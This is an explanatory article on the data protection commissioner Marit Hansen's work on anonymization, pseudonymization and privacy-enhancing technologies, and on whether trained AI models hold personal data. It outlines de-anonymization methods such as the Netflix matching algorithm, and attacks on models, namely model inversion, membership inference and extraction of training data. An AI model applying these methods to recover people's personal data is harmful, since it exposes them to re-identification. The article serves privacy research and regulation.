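# Marit Hansen on anonymization, pseudonymization and privacy-enhancing technologies for AI training

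## Marit Hansen, the basic terms and the early failures of anonymization (to 2018)

Marit Hansen is a German computer scientist who has spent most of her career at a data protection authority. She works on techniques that let organizations use data about people without exposing them. Anonymization changes personal data so that nobody can link it to a person any more. Pseudonymization replaces names with codes and stores the key separately. Both are privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which reduce the personal data a system processes or reveals while still letting it do its job. These techniques matter for artificial intelligence because developers train models on large collections of text, images and records, much of it about identifiable people, and European data protection law stops applying once data are anonymous. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 over training data are largely about terms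 that Hansen has helped to define since 2000.

Hansen joined the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein in 1995, as she told Bachmann and Bialski in *The terms of anonymity*. She succeeded Thilo Weichert as state commissioner in September 2015 (Albig, *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert*, 2015). The commissioner heads the Independent Centre for Data Protection (ULD), which supervises public bodies and companies in the state. It investigates complaints, can order an organization to change or stop its processing, and can fine companies. In 2025 it received more than 2,200 reports of violations, about 40 percent more than the year before, and imposed five fines totalling over €280,000, according to MLex's *Schleswig-Holstein sees 40% increase in reports of data offenses* (2026). Hansen was in office in June 2026, but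 her status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. On 30 September, ntv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026) announced a new state commissioner and an imminent handover, but its regional heading covers both Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, so the report may be about Hamburg.

Some public sources are better evidence of Hansen's own views than others. She lectures on privacy technology at Kiel University, and her slides carry a notice that legal opinions are the speaker's own. ULD's annual reports, most recently *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026 des Unabhängigen Landeszentrums für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein* (2026), appear in her name as commissioner but record the work of the whole office. Papers of the DSK, the conference of Germany's independent data protection authorities, and of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), its EU counterpart, are collective texts. Her office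 takes part in that work, but a statement in a DSK paper does not prove that she personally agrees with it.

### Personal, pseudonymized and anonymous data in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers only personal data. Article 4(1) defines these as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, which in practice means a living one. A person who can be identified only indirectly still counts as identifiable. A name is enough to identify someone, and an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or some feature of a person's physical, genetic, economic or social identity may be too. Hansen (2026), in her June lecture *Datenschutz und Technik IV*, equates "not personal" with "anonymous".

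Article 4(5) defines pseudonymization as processing after which nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, such as a key, a lookup table or outside knowledge. The definition also requires whoever holds the additional information to keep it separately and protect it with technical and organizational measures. The link to the person still exists but is kept out of reach, which Hansen calls "gezielte Nichtverfügbarkeit" (deliberate unavailability).

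The GDPR's articles do not define anonymization. The test is in Recital 26, part of the explanatory preamble. To decide whether a person is identifiable, one has to consider all the means, including singling out, that the controller (the organization responsible for the processing) or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. That likelihood depends on objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available at the time of processing and technological developments. If nobody can identify the person by such means, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply, whether the purpose is research, statistics or anything else. A purely theoretical chance of identification therefore does not make data personal, but an organization has to consider the means others are reasonably likely to use as well as its own.

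Hansen points out that anonymization and pseudonymization are themselves processing under the GDPR, because each takes personal data as its input, and that both therefore need a legal basis. People often miss these points. A hospital that strips names from patient records before passing them on needs a legal basis for removing the names, even if the resulting data is anonymous.

Her other point is that pseudonymized data stay personal for everyone who can link them to the person. A year earlier, in *Datenschutz und Technik IV*, Hansen (2025) used the same slide but stated without qualification that such data are "still personal!". Between the two lectures, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymized data are not personal for every recipient in every case, and the 2026 slides include a long digression on the ruling. Her new wording allows that the data may not be personal for someone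 who holds them but cannot link them to the person.

### Anonymity from an attacker's perspective

Long before the GDPR, Hansen tried to settle what these words meant for engineers. She told Bachmann and Bialski that by 2000 her authority knew "how much misunderstanding there could be between lawyers and computer scientists". Even Schleswig-Holstein's statute and the federal statute defined anonymization differently. At a workshop in Berkeley that year, she and Andreas Pfitzmann, a computer scientist at Dresden, began to argue over a common vocabulary. They put a paper on the vocabulary online, invited comments and revised it for ten years. The last version, dated August 2010, is Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*.

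The paper describes a communication network in which senders send messages to recipients while an attacker watches. The term "attacker" is morally neutral and can include a police force with a warrant. The paper assumes that the attacker can see everything, a habit Hansen traces to David Chaum, the cryptographer who invented the mix. A mix is a relay that collects messages from many senders and passes them on in random order, so that an observer cannot match outgoing messages to incoming ones. Chaum reasoned that a system that withstands an all-seeing observer will withstand every weaker one. Hansen recalled that nobody at the workshop thought such an observer existed, but she has since concluded that one does.

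In this vocabulary, a person is anonymous if "the attacker cannot sufficiently identify the subject within a set of subjects". This set, called the anonymity set, contains everyone who, as far as the attacker can tell, might be that person. The definition includes "sufficiently" because anonymity comes in degrees, and an application may need a threshold at which it begins. In the April 2010 version, Pfitzmann and Hansen also considered a simpler definition, that the attacker cannot find out a person's real name. They rejected it as too narrow because the name is irrelevant for many purposes.

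An invented example illustrates the definition. A clinic publishes one line per patient, without names. One line describes a woman in her fifties from the northern district who visited in March and June and was treated for depression. Twelve of the clinic's patients are women in their fifties from that district. A neighbour knows all twelve and wants to know whose line it is. The last column gives the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest for anonymity. For *n* equally likely candidates, it is log₂ *n* bits.

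| What the neighbour knows | Candidates left | Chance of a correct guess | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the published line | 12 | 1 in 12 | 3.6 bits |
| Which of the women drove to the clinic in March | 4 | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| That two of these four spent all of June abroad | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| That one of the last two was at work on every clinic day in June | 1 | certain | 0 bits |

The published line is the same in every row, so all the loss of anonymity comes from facts that the clinic never released and could not have removed. Pfitzmann and Hansen define anonymity relative to an attacker because attackers start with different knowledge. A receptionist with the appointment book, for example, would have started at the bottom row. They also assume that attackers forget nothing, so the anonymity set for a given item can stay the same or shrink but never grow. The anonymity delta,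 their term for a person's anonymity after the attacker's observations minus that person's anonymity before them, is therefore zero or negative. For the neighbour it is 0 − 3.6 = −3.6 bits.

The size of the set can also be misleading. If the neighbour is left with two candidates but has reason to think one is nine times as likely as the other, the entropy is about 0.5 bits, instead of the 1 bit it would be if both were equally likely. Adding a hundred unlikely women to the table would barely increase the likelier candidate's anonymity. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that a system can offer strong anonymity on average but hardly any to particular people who are "likely suspects".

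Unlinkability, their second main property, holds when an attacker cannot sufficiently tell whether two items are related. With ten possible senders, two messages are unlinkable if the probability the attacker assigns to both coming from the same person stays close to one in ten. Anonymity usually erodes through linking, because messages that could each have come from many people may together fit only one.

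A pseudonym is an identifier other than one of the person's real names. The term refers to the mechanism, regardless of how well it hides the holder's identity. That protection depends largely on how widely the holder uses the pseudonym. A *person pseudonym*, such as a mobile phone number, is used in many contexts, so an observer can link the holder's activities across them. An observer can link much less when the holder uses a *transaction pseudonym*, which serves for only one transaction.

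All of this rests on data minimization, now a principle of the GDPR, under which an organization may process only the data necessary for its purpose. Pfitzmann and Hansen understood it as reducing first the opportunities to collect personal data, then the collection itself, then the time for which anyone stores the data. They called it the only generic strategy for anonymity, "since all correct personal data help to identify". The word "correct" matters because they set aside methods that protect people by giving the attacker false information. *Privacy Terminology and Concepts* (Hansen and co-authors, 2012), which presented the vocabulary to the engineers who write internet standards, also left those methods out. Hansen's later lectures, however, list differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to results, among the data-minimizing techniques.

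It is less clear how far the terminology applies beyond networks. Pfitzmann and Hansen noted that their definition of anonymity also fits people who appear in a database. But they assumed that an attacker learns nothing from the content of messages, because encryption can hide it, whereas a database is useful only if somebody can read it. Hansen told Bachmann and Bialski that the debates on big data would not fit well into the paper's structure. A medical database may look harmless until someone links it to another one. She stopped revising the paper after Pfitzmann's death, partly because she missed arguing with him and partly because changes she made as head of a supervisory authority could become political.

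### Unlinkability, transparency and intervenability

Data protection involves more than hiding people's identities. In *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (2015), Hansen, Meiko Jensen and Martin Rost set out three goals to complement the classic computer security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Unlinkability is broader here than in the terminology paper. It means that nobody should be able to link personal data across domains that serve different purposes, such as a health insurer's records and an employer's. Transparency means that people can understand and reconstruct the processing, including its legal and organizational aspects. Intervenability means that people can intervene in the processing, especially the people whose data is processed, for example to correct or erase their data or object to its use.

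The three authors expected these goals to conflict, and Hansen devotes several slides to an example, Article 11 GDPR. An organization that does not need to identify people need not collect or keep additional information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, that person's rights of access, correction and erasure no longer apply, unless they supply information that makes identification possible. Her examples are cookies and IP addresses. Good unlinkability therefore reduces people's control, and Hansen leaves her students with difficult practical questions, such as how an organization should inform someone it cannot identify.

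### AOL and Netflix

Hansen still teaches two cases from 2006 under the heading "Bad Anonymization". In August of that year, the US internet company AOL published some 20 million search queries for researchers to use, collected from about 650,000 users over three months. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but within days *New York Times* reporters had identified user 4417749. She had searched for businesses in her small town in Georgia and for several people who shared her surname, Arnold, which left few candidates. She told the reporters that the queries were her "whole personal life".

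The queries themselves supplied the additional information needed to identify users, without anyone stealing AOL's table of numbers and accounts. On her slide, Hansen corrects the word "anonymised" to "somewhat pseudonymised". The flaw was that AOL gave each user one number for all their searches, which is a person pseudonym in the terms of her paper with Pfitzmann. Transaction pseudonyms, with a separate number for each query, would have kept the queries apart, but they would not have hidden a query that contained a full name, and they would have made the logs much less useful to researchers studying how people search.

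In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published just over 100 million film ratings from some 480,000 customers for a competition to improve its recommendations. Each record held a random customer number, the films, the ratings from one to five stars and their dates. Hansen's slide quotes an assurance that the anonymity of the data was comparable to the strictest federal standards for health information. The slide gives about the right number of customers, 500,000, but only 10 million ratings.

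Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, two computer scientists then at the University of Texas, attacked these data in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008). They assumed that an attacker knows a little about one customer's viewing, perhaps from a chat at work, and that some of this knowledge is wrong. Their algorithm scores every record in the data set by how closely its ratings and dates match what the attacker knows. Matches on rarely rated films count for more because fewer customers share them. The algorithm accepts the best-scoring record only if it beats the runner-up by 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. Otherwise it reports no match.

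There was usually such a margin. Eight ratings, two of them entirely wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99 percent of the records. For 68 percent, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. The paper's title describes the data as sparse because each customer had rated only a small selection of the nearly 18,000 films, and hardly any two selections were alike.

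Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried real outside knowledge, using reviews that people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), many under their own names. In a sample of about 50 IMDb users, they found two whose Netflix records stood out from all others, by roughly 28 and 15 standard deviations. This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because the sample was tiny and nobody could check the two matches against Netflix's customer list. The 99 percent figure describes what an attacker could do with eight known ratings, not the share of customers who were actually exposed. The experiment did show that the outside knowledge existed and that the match needed no access to Netflix's systems. A customer who had publicly reviewed a few harmless films could reveal every other film they had rated.

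Hansen's slide also lists two later cases. New York released records of taxi trips with the licence numbers scrambled by a hash function, a fixed calculation that is hard to reverse. There were so few possible licence numbers that a programmer computed the hash of every one. In January 2018, a public map of joggers' routes from a fitness app turned out to show the outlines of military bases.

### Three risks, and a fourth dimension

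Hansen sorts such failures by three risks from a 2014 opinion on anonymization techniques, adopted by the working party of EU data protection authorities that preceded the EDPB. *Singling out* means isolating one individual's records in a data set. *Linkability* means connecting two or more records about the same person or group, within one data set or across several. *Inference* means deducing, with significant probability, the value of one attribute from the values of others. The working party described two families of countermeasures: randomization, which alters the data, and generalization, which makes them less precise, for instance by cutting the postcode 24103 to 241**.

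In the Netflix data, a combination of a few films singled out a customer, and the IMDb reviews linked that customer to a name. The AOL numbers linked each user's searches from the start. Inference differs from singling out and linking because it can succeed without identifying any record. If every line in the clinic's table that might belong to a certain woman shows the same diagnosis, the neighbour learns it without knowing which line is hers. Hansen's lectures present this as the standard weakness of k-anonymity, a method that makes each record match at least *k* − 1 others. A wrong inference can also harm someone. User 4417749 had searched for "hand tremors" and "bipolar", and a reader of the logs might have concluded that she was ill. She told the *New York Times* that she often looked up illnesses for worried friends.

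All three risks change over time. Recital 26 refers to available technology and to technological developments, and Hansen's note in the margin is "today and in future". Her slides distinguish data that are identifiable throughout, data that will become identifiable later, and data that are anonymous. On the day of publication, nobody may be able to tell the last two apart, because the difference depends on what other people go on to publish and how easy it becomes to compare data sets. An organization that keeps its data in house can repeat the assessment every few years and withdraw what has become risky. But as Hansen said to Bachmann and Bialski, "If information is out, it is out." AOL took its file down within days, by which time others had copied it.

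## From published data sets to trained models (2019–2024)

Unlike AOL and Netflix, which published records, developers of AI systems mostly keep the records and release a model. A model is a large set of numbers (parameters) that developers adjust during training until its outputs fit the training data. If nobody could recover anything about a person from those numbers, training would be a kind of anonymization. The German authorities did not assume this even in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

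### The DSK's advice of 2019

The DSK's *Hambacher Erklärung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (April 2019) sets out seven legal requirements for AI, several of which concern training data. Anyone who collected personal data for one purpose may train a system on them only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Data minimization applies even though training sets are usually large, and checking what is necessary may show that completely anonymous data are enough. The declaration names pseudonymization as a suitable safeguard, but adds that data are not pseudonymized just because an individual seems to disappear in a large mass of them. Researchers had already identified individual subscribers in the large data set published by Netflix.

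In the declaration, the DSK conceded that no specific technical standards for AI existed yet. In November the DSK (2019) followed with a position paper on technical and organizational measures, which covers an AI system from its design to its operation. Where possible, developers should use data that do not relate to a person, such as program-generated (synthetic) data or sufficiently anonymized data. They should reduce raw data to a few variables that they understand well, and estimate beforehand how much data they need for an acceptable error rate. They should also write down what influence they expect each category of data to have, and check this during training and use. The DSK cautioned that reducing the data too one-sidedly can make the model a poor representation of its subject.

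The DSK recommended that, depending on the purpose, the finished model should contain, or be able to reproduce, only the personal data it needs to reach a set level of quality. A system for telling people from other objects, for example, must not also be able to identify individuals from its training set. The DSK thus already assumed that a model can hold personal data, which was later disputed. It also recommended removing any link to a person from a system's outputs before feeding them back into training, and suggested "Anonymisierung/Pseudonymisierung" for this. That wording is loose, since only anonymization removes the link.

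Anonymizing training data means losing some of the information in them. Hansen's office, ULD, reported in its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024) that some organizations, often in medical research, want to anonymize their data, keep the full information content and process the result outside the GDPR. The office considers this impossible. If the information content stays the same, the data may still relate to people, and the organization needs a legal basis. The office was more worried about organizations that pass on supposedly anonymous data and only afterwards find out that the data are personal.

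At a summer school in Oslo on 11 August 2023, Hansen described the 2019 papers as documents of the type "Hey, everybody, want to know how to do it right?" But by then companies had already trained large language models on text from all over the internet, and much of her lecture was about what anyone could still do about it. In 2025 the DSK added guidance meant mainly for makers and developers of AI systems.

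### Is a trained model personal data?

Hansen (2023) included a slide titled "AI Model – personal data?" in *AI and Data Protection*. The slide contains no answer, only a link to *Algorithms that remember*, a 2018 paper by Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards. Veale, Binns and Edwards drew on security research to argue that training is not a one-way process, because someone with access to a model can sometimes infer information about its training data. They discussed two kinds of attack that do this.

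In *model inversion*, the attacker uses a model to infer unknown attributes of people in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model that recommends a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and a genetic marker. An insurer that obtains the model and knows one patient's age, weight and dose can try each possible value of the marker and pick the one for which the model's recommendation is closest to the patient's actual dose. If such guesses are equally accurate for patients whose records the hospital never used, the insurer has exploited a general medical pattern. The model has leaked training data only to the extent that the guesses are more accurate for people in the training set.

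In *membership inference*, the attacker determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This works because models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones. If every record came from patients of an HIV clinic, membership reveals the person's diagnosis.

Veale, Binns and Edwards compared a model vulnerable to such attacks with pseudonymized data. Nobody can read the personal data in the model directly, but an attacker can use their own data set as the additional information that links it back to people. They limited their conclusion to some models and treated it partly as an experiment to see which rights and duties would follow. If a model is personal data, people can ask for access to the data it holds about them or for erasure, and anyone who receives a copy needs a legal basis for keeping it.

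Language models are open to a more direct attack called *extraction*, in which someone gets the model to output passages from its training data. This is possible because models memorize, or retain, parts of that data.

### Opting out, removal, unlearning and filtering

Hansen's slides then list four possible protections for people whose data might end up in a model, each with a question mark. She did not explain there how the methods might fail, but their weaknesses are well known.

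*Opting out* takes place before collection. A website's operator can ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages by listing those pages in a robots.txt file, or can mark a page with a "noai" flag. Both are requests, which a company collecting data can ignore, and neither affects copies that it already has. For data protection, they have the further problem that only the operator can make them, not the people whose data are on the pages. A woman named in a local newspaper's report, for example, cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt. Article 21 of the GDPR gives her the right to object when an organization processes her data on the basis of its legitimate interests. Hansen asked about this right, "Is that kind of opt-out an option in practice?" To use it, the woman would have to know that a developer has her data, and the developer would have to be able to find them.

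For *removal*, a person sends the provider a request, and Hansen's slide links to an online form. She noted "Effects unclear". The provider might delete the person's data from its stored training set, leave them out of the next training run or block answers about the person. None of this changes the parameters of the model already in use. To block answers about someone, the provider must also store personal data, because it has to keep that person's name on a list.

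*Unlearning* is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records. The reliable way is to retrain it without them, but for a large model this is far too expensive to do for every request. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the data among several smaller models and retraining only the one that used the record, but this may make the overall system less accurate. Other methods adjust the existing parameters until the model stops producing the unwanted information, but it is hard to verify that they have worked. A model may not produce a phone number in any test, yet still produce it when someone phrases the question differently or trains the model further. Hansen marked unlearning as "research!". Another of her slides links to reports of a cruder remedy, in which the US Federal Trade Commission forced companies to delete algorithms along with improperly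 obtained data.

*Filtering* can remove text before training or block outputs afterwards. Hansen illustrated it with a public list of obscene words. Such a list matches fixed strings, so it removes harmless medical texts and misses insults in polite language. Personal data are harder to list. Müller is both a surname and the German word for a miller, and user 4417749's searches had identified her largely through their content. An output filter that blocks one person's name also blocks it for everyone who shares it, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

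Under "Related", Hansen cited a German case about Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed a businessman's name. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew of such a violation. A filter that depends on complaints comes after the harm, and Hansen also listed this problem on a later slide, as "Immediate effects vs. too-late remedies".

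### What the German authorities asked OpenAI

Hansen, who chaired the DSK in 2023, was putting similar questions to OpenAI as a regulator. The company had no main establishment in the EU, so every EU data protection authority had jurisdiction, which in Germany meant the authority of each state. The state authorities drew up a joint questionnaire of about 40 questions. According to DataGuidance's *ULD publishes questionnaire sent to OpenAI on ChatGPT* (2023), Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate were among the states that sent it, and Hansen's office published it on 19 April.

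The questions covered the legal basis for the processing, people's rights, data protection by design, the protection of children, data transfers and the use of the data by other companies. In The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*, Hansen said the authorities wanted to know whether OpenAI had assessed the impact on data protection and "if the data protection risks are under control". They also asked whether the company told people that they could access, correct or delete their data, and "how these rights can be exercised". OpenAI had until 11 June to reply.

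ULD reported that the answers from the summer were not enough for a legal assessment, but the authorities used them to prepare a second list of 79 questions, which they sent in October. This list focused on people's rights and on especially sensitive data, such as health information. The authorities were also interested in what OpenAI had done during training, because that is when a developer decides whether a model learns from personal data at all. In the same report, Hansen's office wrote that it is mostly unclear exactly how AI systems work and that rights such as erasure therefore cannot be implemented. It advised organizations to begin with chatbot uses that involve no personal data, and called for more research and legal discussion.

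### Hamburg's answer

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, answered the question on Hansen's slide. It concluded in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that large language models store no personal data.

The argument begins with tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts text before a model processes it. A typical program divides the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and turns each piece into a number. During training the model learns statistical relations between the pieces, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, effort). The authority then looked at what the EU's Court of Justice had treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers, which all point to a particular person or to something about that person. Because tokens and the relations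 between them do not, the authority considered it irrelevant what means someone has for identifying people.

Researchers have extracted personal data from models, but the HmbBfDI argued that an output can match the training data by coincidence, and that an attacker who wants to be sure has to compare it with the original data, which developers rarely publish. Extraction also takes expertise and time. One reported attack cost only $200, but the authority pointed out that this covered the queries and not the skilled work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Under the Court's case law, means of identification do not count if they are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and the authority thought that both might be true of extraction. In a footnote, it set aside model inversion and membership inference, the two attacks on which Veale, Binns and Edwards had based their argument,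 because they show at most the probability that a developer used certain data.

The HmbBfDI concluded that a company does not process personal data merely by storing a language model on its server. People could demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. Another organization's use of a model would not be unlawful just because the developer had trained it unlawfully. The HmbBfDI still required a legal basis for training on personal data, and it recommended synthetic data for further training and filters against extraction.

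The argument from tokens is weak, because an ordinary text file also stores a name as a series of numbers for single letters, which carry information about Mia Müller only through their order. The HmbBfDI answered that a model generates text from probabilities and does not retrieve it. This is true of most of what a model produces, but after the right opening words the continuation of a memorized passage can be almost certain. The authority also distinguished models from encrypted files, because no key restores all the training data. But the GDPR applies even if someone can recover only one person's phone number.

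The argument from effort is better, because Recital 26 makes identifiability depend on cost and on the means people are likely to use. But both differ between models and change as attacks improve, so effort is a reason to test a particular model and cannot show that language models in general contain no personal data.

The HmbBfDI wrote that training data can occasionally be extracted from models that have had further training for a specific task. But in a 2021 paper that the authority cites, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages, including names and contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model without such training. In 2025 and 2026, researchers recovered long stretches of some well-known books almost word for word from much newer models. Models retain text far more readily if it occurs many times in the training data, so recovering a famous book is poor evidence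 that anyone could extract a private person's details that appeared on a single web page.

### The positions of Hansen's office and the EDPB

Hansen's slides had left the question open. The closest thing to her own answer is her office's view in ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2025), under a heading that translates as "AI doesn't do magic". The office holds that nobody can rule out in general that language models contain personal data. It says current research suggests that a model trained on personal data retains information about those data, citing the complex way models represent information and the demonstrated extraction of training data. It adds that alignment, meaning training a model to follow set rules, does not reliably stop it from outputting personal data.

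Organizations therefore have to observe data protection law when they use a language model or pass it on, even if they do not intend to process personal data with it. The ULD sees a role for filters, because an organization runs a model within a larger system where it can check inputs and outputs. Filters can reduce the risks and may make lawful use possible. Those risks are hard to assess because often only the provider knows what the training data were, but the organization that uses the model remains responsible.

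The EDPB reached a similar position in December 2024, in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. Authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It qualifies only if the likelihood that someone could identify people from it, or extract their data through queries, is insignificant. The EDPB also disagreed with Hamburg about unlawful training. As the ULD summarized it, a developer's violation can affect whether others may use the model later, unless someone can show that the model is effectively anonymous. A company that buys a model therefore has a reason to ask how the developer trained it, whereas on Hamburg's view it could leave that question to the developer. Hamburg reportedly gave up its position later, but this is unconfirmed.

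### Harm to people outside the training data

All these positions depend on whether a model contains personal data. Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, and Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, object that this overlooks what people can do with an anonymous model. For example, the DSK noted in the Hambach Declaration that AI systems can detect depression from the way someone speaks to a voice assistant, which may help a doctor but is open to abuse. Suppose that volunteers provide recordings for such a system and that the researchers anonymize everything perfectly. The volunteers would not be harmed, but an employer who obtained the model could still use it to reject job applicants who never took part in the research.

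The GDPR applies when the employer records and analyses an applicant's voice, but it does not restrict the sale of an anonymous model to the employer. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff therefore want to extend purpose limitation from data to models, so that a model trained for medical research could not be used in recruitment.

The DSK had recognized part of this problem in 2019. Its example was a music recommendation system whose suggestions someone could use to train another system to predict political views. The DSK admitted that technology cannot always prevent such links. It asked organizations to make sure that the systems they operate do not produce results of this kind, which helps only if the organizations want to comply.

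Better anonymization would not solve this problem, and some of Hansen's examples in Oslo were not about re-identification. One was a "gender penalty" in systems used to detect welfare fraud, where the harm lies in how a system scores people. Hansen listed "Fairness by design" next to security and data protection by design, with "who defines?" in brackets. Her work with Felix Bieker that year on data justice by design also starts with the people who build systems. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff instead want the law to limit what anyone may do with a finished model.

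## Protective techniques in AI development (2025–2026)

Before training a model, its developer has to decide in what form to include personal data, whatever the law lets people do with the finished model. Hansen's June 2026 lecture covers a range of techniques for this, most of them much older than today's AI. Techniques for statistical data either alter the values, for example by swapping them between records, or reduce detail, as generalization and suppression do.

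### Generalization and suppression

Hansen generalizes ages as well as postcodes, so that 24 becomes 20–29. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of the attributes by which an outsider might recognize someone occurs in at least *k* records. In this invented table, *k* is 2:

| Postcode | Age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 241** | 20–29 | asthma |
| 241** | 20–29 | asthma |
| 241** | 30–39 | diabetes |
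| 241** | 30–39 | depression |

In the clinic's table, both rows that might belong to a certain 24-year-old show the same diagnosis. Hansen's solution to this homogeneity problem is l-diversity, which requires at least *l* different sensitive values in each group. The second group has two, diabetes and depression, so a colleague who knows that the 35-year-old in it does not have diabetes can infer depression. Hansen covers such additional knowledge on a separate slide. Counting different values also does not account for how often each one occurs, so a group of 100 patients satisfies *l* = 2 even if 99 of them have the same diagnosis.

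Both methods suit tables with a few columns, and someone has to decide in advance which columns an outsider might know. In the Netflix data, every film was such a column, and Netflix would have had to delete most of the ratings to make its customers look alike. The free text used to train language models has no columns.

Suppression removes conspicuous values. Hansen's example counts people by hair and eye colour:

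| | Brown eyes | Blue eyes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Brown hair | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 30 |

In Hansen's table of hair and eye colour, the conspicuous value is the 2, the number of blond people with brown eyes. Deleting only that value doesn't hide it, because readers can subtract the 10 blond people with blue eyes from the total of 12 blond people. Hansen therefore replaces all four inner cells with asterisks and keeps the totals. But anyone who then learns one cell can work out the other three. If they know that two blond people have brown eyes, they can calculate that 12 − 2 = 10 blond people have blue eyes, 14 − 2 = 12 brown-haired people have brown eyes, and 18 − 12 = 6 brown-haired people have blue eyes.

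In another version, Hansen gives a range of possible values in each cell, such as 0 to 14 for brown hair with brown eyes. Readers can use the totals to narrow some of these ranges. Only 12 people are blond, so at least 2 of the 14 people with brown eyes and at least 4 of the 16 with blue eyes must have brown hair.

### Randomized response and differential privacy

Randomized response lets people protect themselves from whoever is collecting the data. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin. In the version on Hansen's slide, respondents who get heads give the opposite of the true answer, and the rest answer truthfully. The coin has to be biased, because with a fair one about half the answers would be yes whatever the truth was.

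Suppose a coin toss makes respondents answer truthfully with probability 0.75 and give the opposite answer otherwise, and 40 percent of 1,000 respondents say yes. If the true share is *p*, then 0.40 = 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), so *p* = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 30 percent. Of the 300 people whose true answer is yes, 225 say yes, as do 175 of the other 700. A yes therefore raises the probability that a person's true answer is yes from 30 to 56 percent, but doesn't prove it.

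Hansen suggests using the method for surveys of IT security, where organizations may not want to admit to an attack. The resulting estimate is less precise, with a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone simply told the truth. Matching that precision would take between four and five times as many respondents.

Differential privacy extends the idea to calculations of any kind. Hansen explains it without a formula: noise hides individuals while general statistics remain available, and a parameter sets the balance between noise and usefulness. In the usual definition, a randomized procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible results,

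Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less one person's data can change the probability of any result. The second parameter, δ, is a tiny allowance for exceptions. In the survey above, someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no (0.75 against 0.25). So e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero.

But these losses add up. If someone answers the same question ten times, with a new toss each time, the ratio can reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Anyone who collects data repeatedly therefore has to limit the total loss, and this limit is called the privacy budget.

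Hansen's example is Apple, which adds noise on users' devices before it collects data such as which emojis they type. Her slides also cite a critique, *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), by Jun Tang and colleagues. They found that ε was 1 or 2 for each item a computer sent, but that the system allowed a total of up to 16 each day. Since e^16 is almost nine million, the guarantee for even one day is close to meaningless. This bound is a worst case and does not show that Apple learned anything about any particular user, but it does show that a company can truthfully advertise differential privacy while guaranteeing very little.

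Hansen also covers Bloom filters, which let one organization check names against another's list without seeing it. The list's owner starts with a row of zeros and runs each name through several hash functions. Each function gives a position in the row, and the owner sets that position to one. If any of a new name's positions still holds a zero, the name is not on the list. If all hold ones, it probably is, but other names may have set them by chance. Anyone who has the filter can also test guesses, much as the programmer did with New York's taxi licences.

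### Federated learning, synthetic data and AnoMed

Hansen's office, ULD, is studying how to use such techniques in AI as part of TRUMAN, a project funded by the European Commission. According to ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), TRUMAN is considering federated learning, synthetic data and differential privacy. The office expects conflicts between goals, such as complete data and data minimization.

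Federated learning trains a shared model without gathering the data in one place. Suppose five hospitals want to train a model to recognize tumours. A server sends each hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and returns only the changes to the parameters, which the server averages to update the model for the next round. The scans never leave the hospitals, but researchers have reconstructed training images from such changes. The finished model can also memorize data, just as a centrally trained model can. Federated learning thus limits who sees the original records, but noise or encryption is also needed to limit what the changes reveal.

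A developer can train a generator on real records and then work with the synthetic records it produces. The generator is itself a model and may reproduce an unusual patient's record almost unchanged. If the developer prevents this, the synthetic data may lack the rare cases that medical researchers need. Like anonymization, training the generator on patient records requires a legal basis.

AnoMed, a research cluster on anonymization in medicine led by the University of Lübeck, began a second three-year phase in January 2026. The ULD contributes mainly legal expertise. The team distinguishes two ways of combining health data. One brings together the same data about many people, such as national figures for a European overview. A federated analysis can do this while all the data stay at their sources. The other combines different data about the same person, such as health, diet and fitness,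 which requires linking the records. For this the team proposes pseudonyms that allow linking only within a single analysis. These resemble the transaction pseudonyms in Hansen's paper with Pfitzmann.

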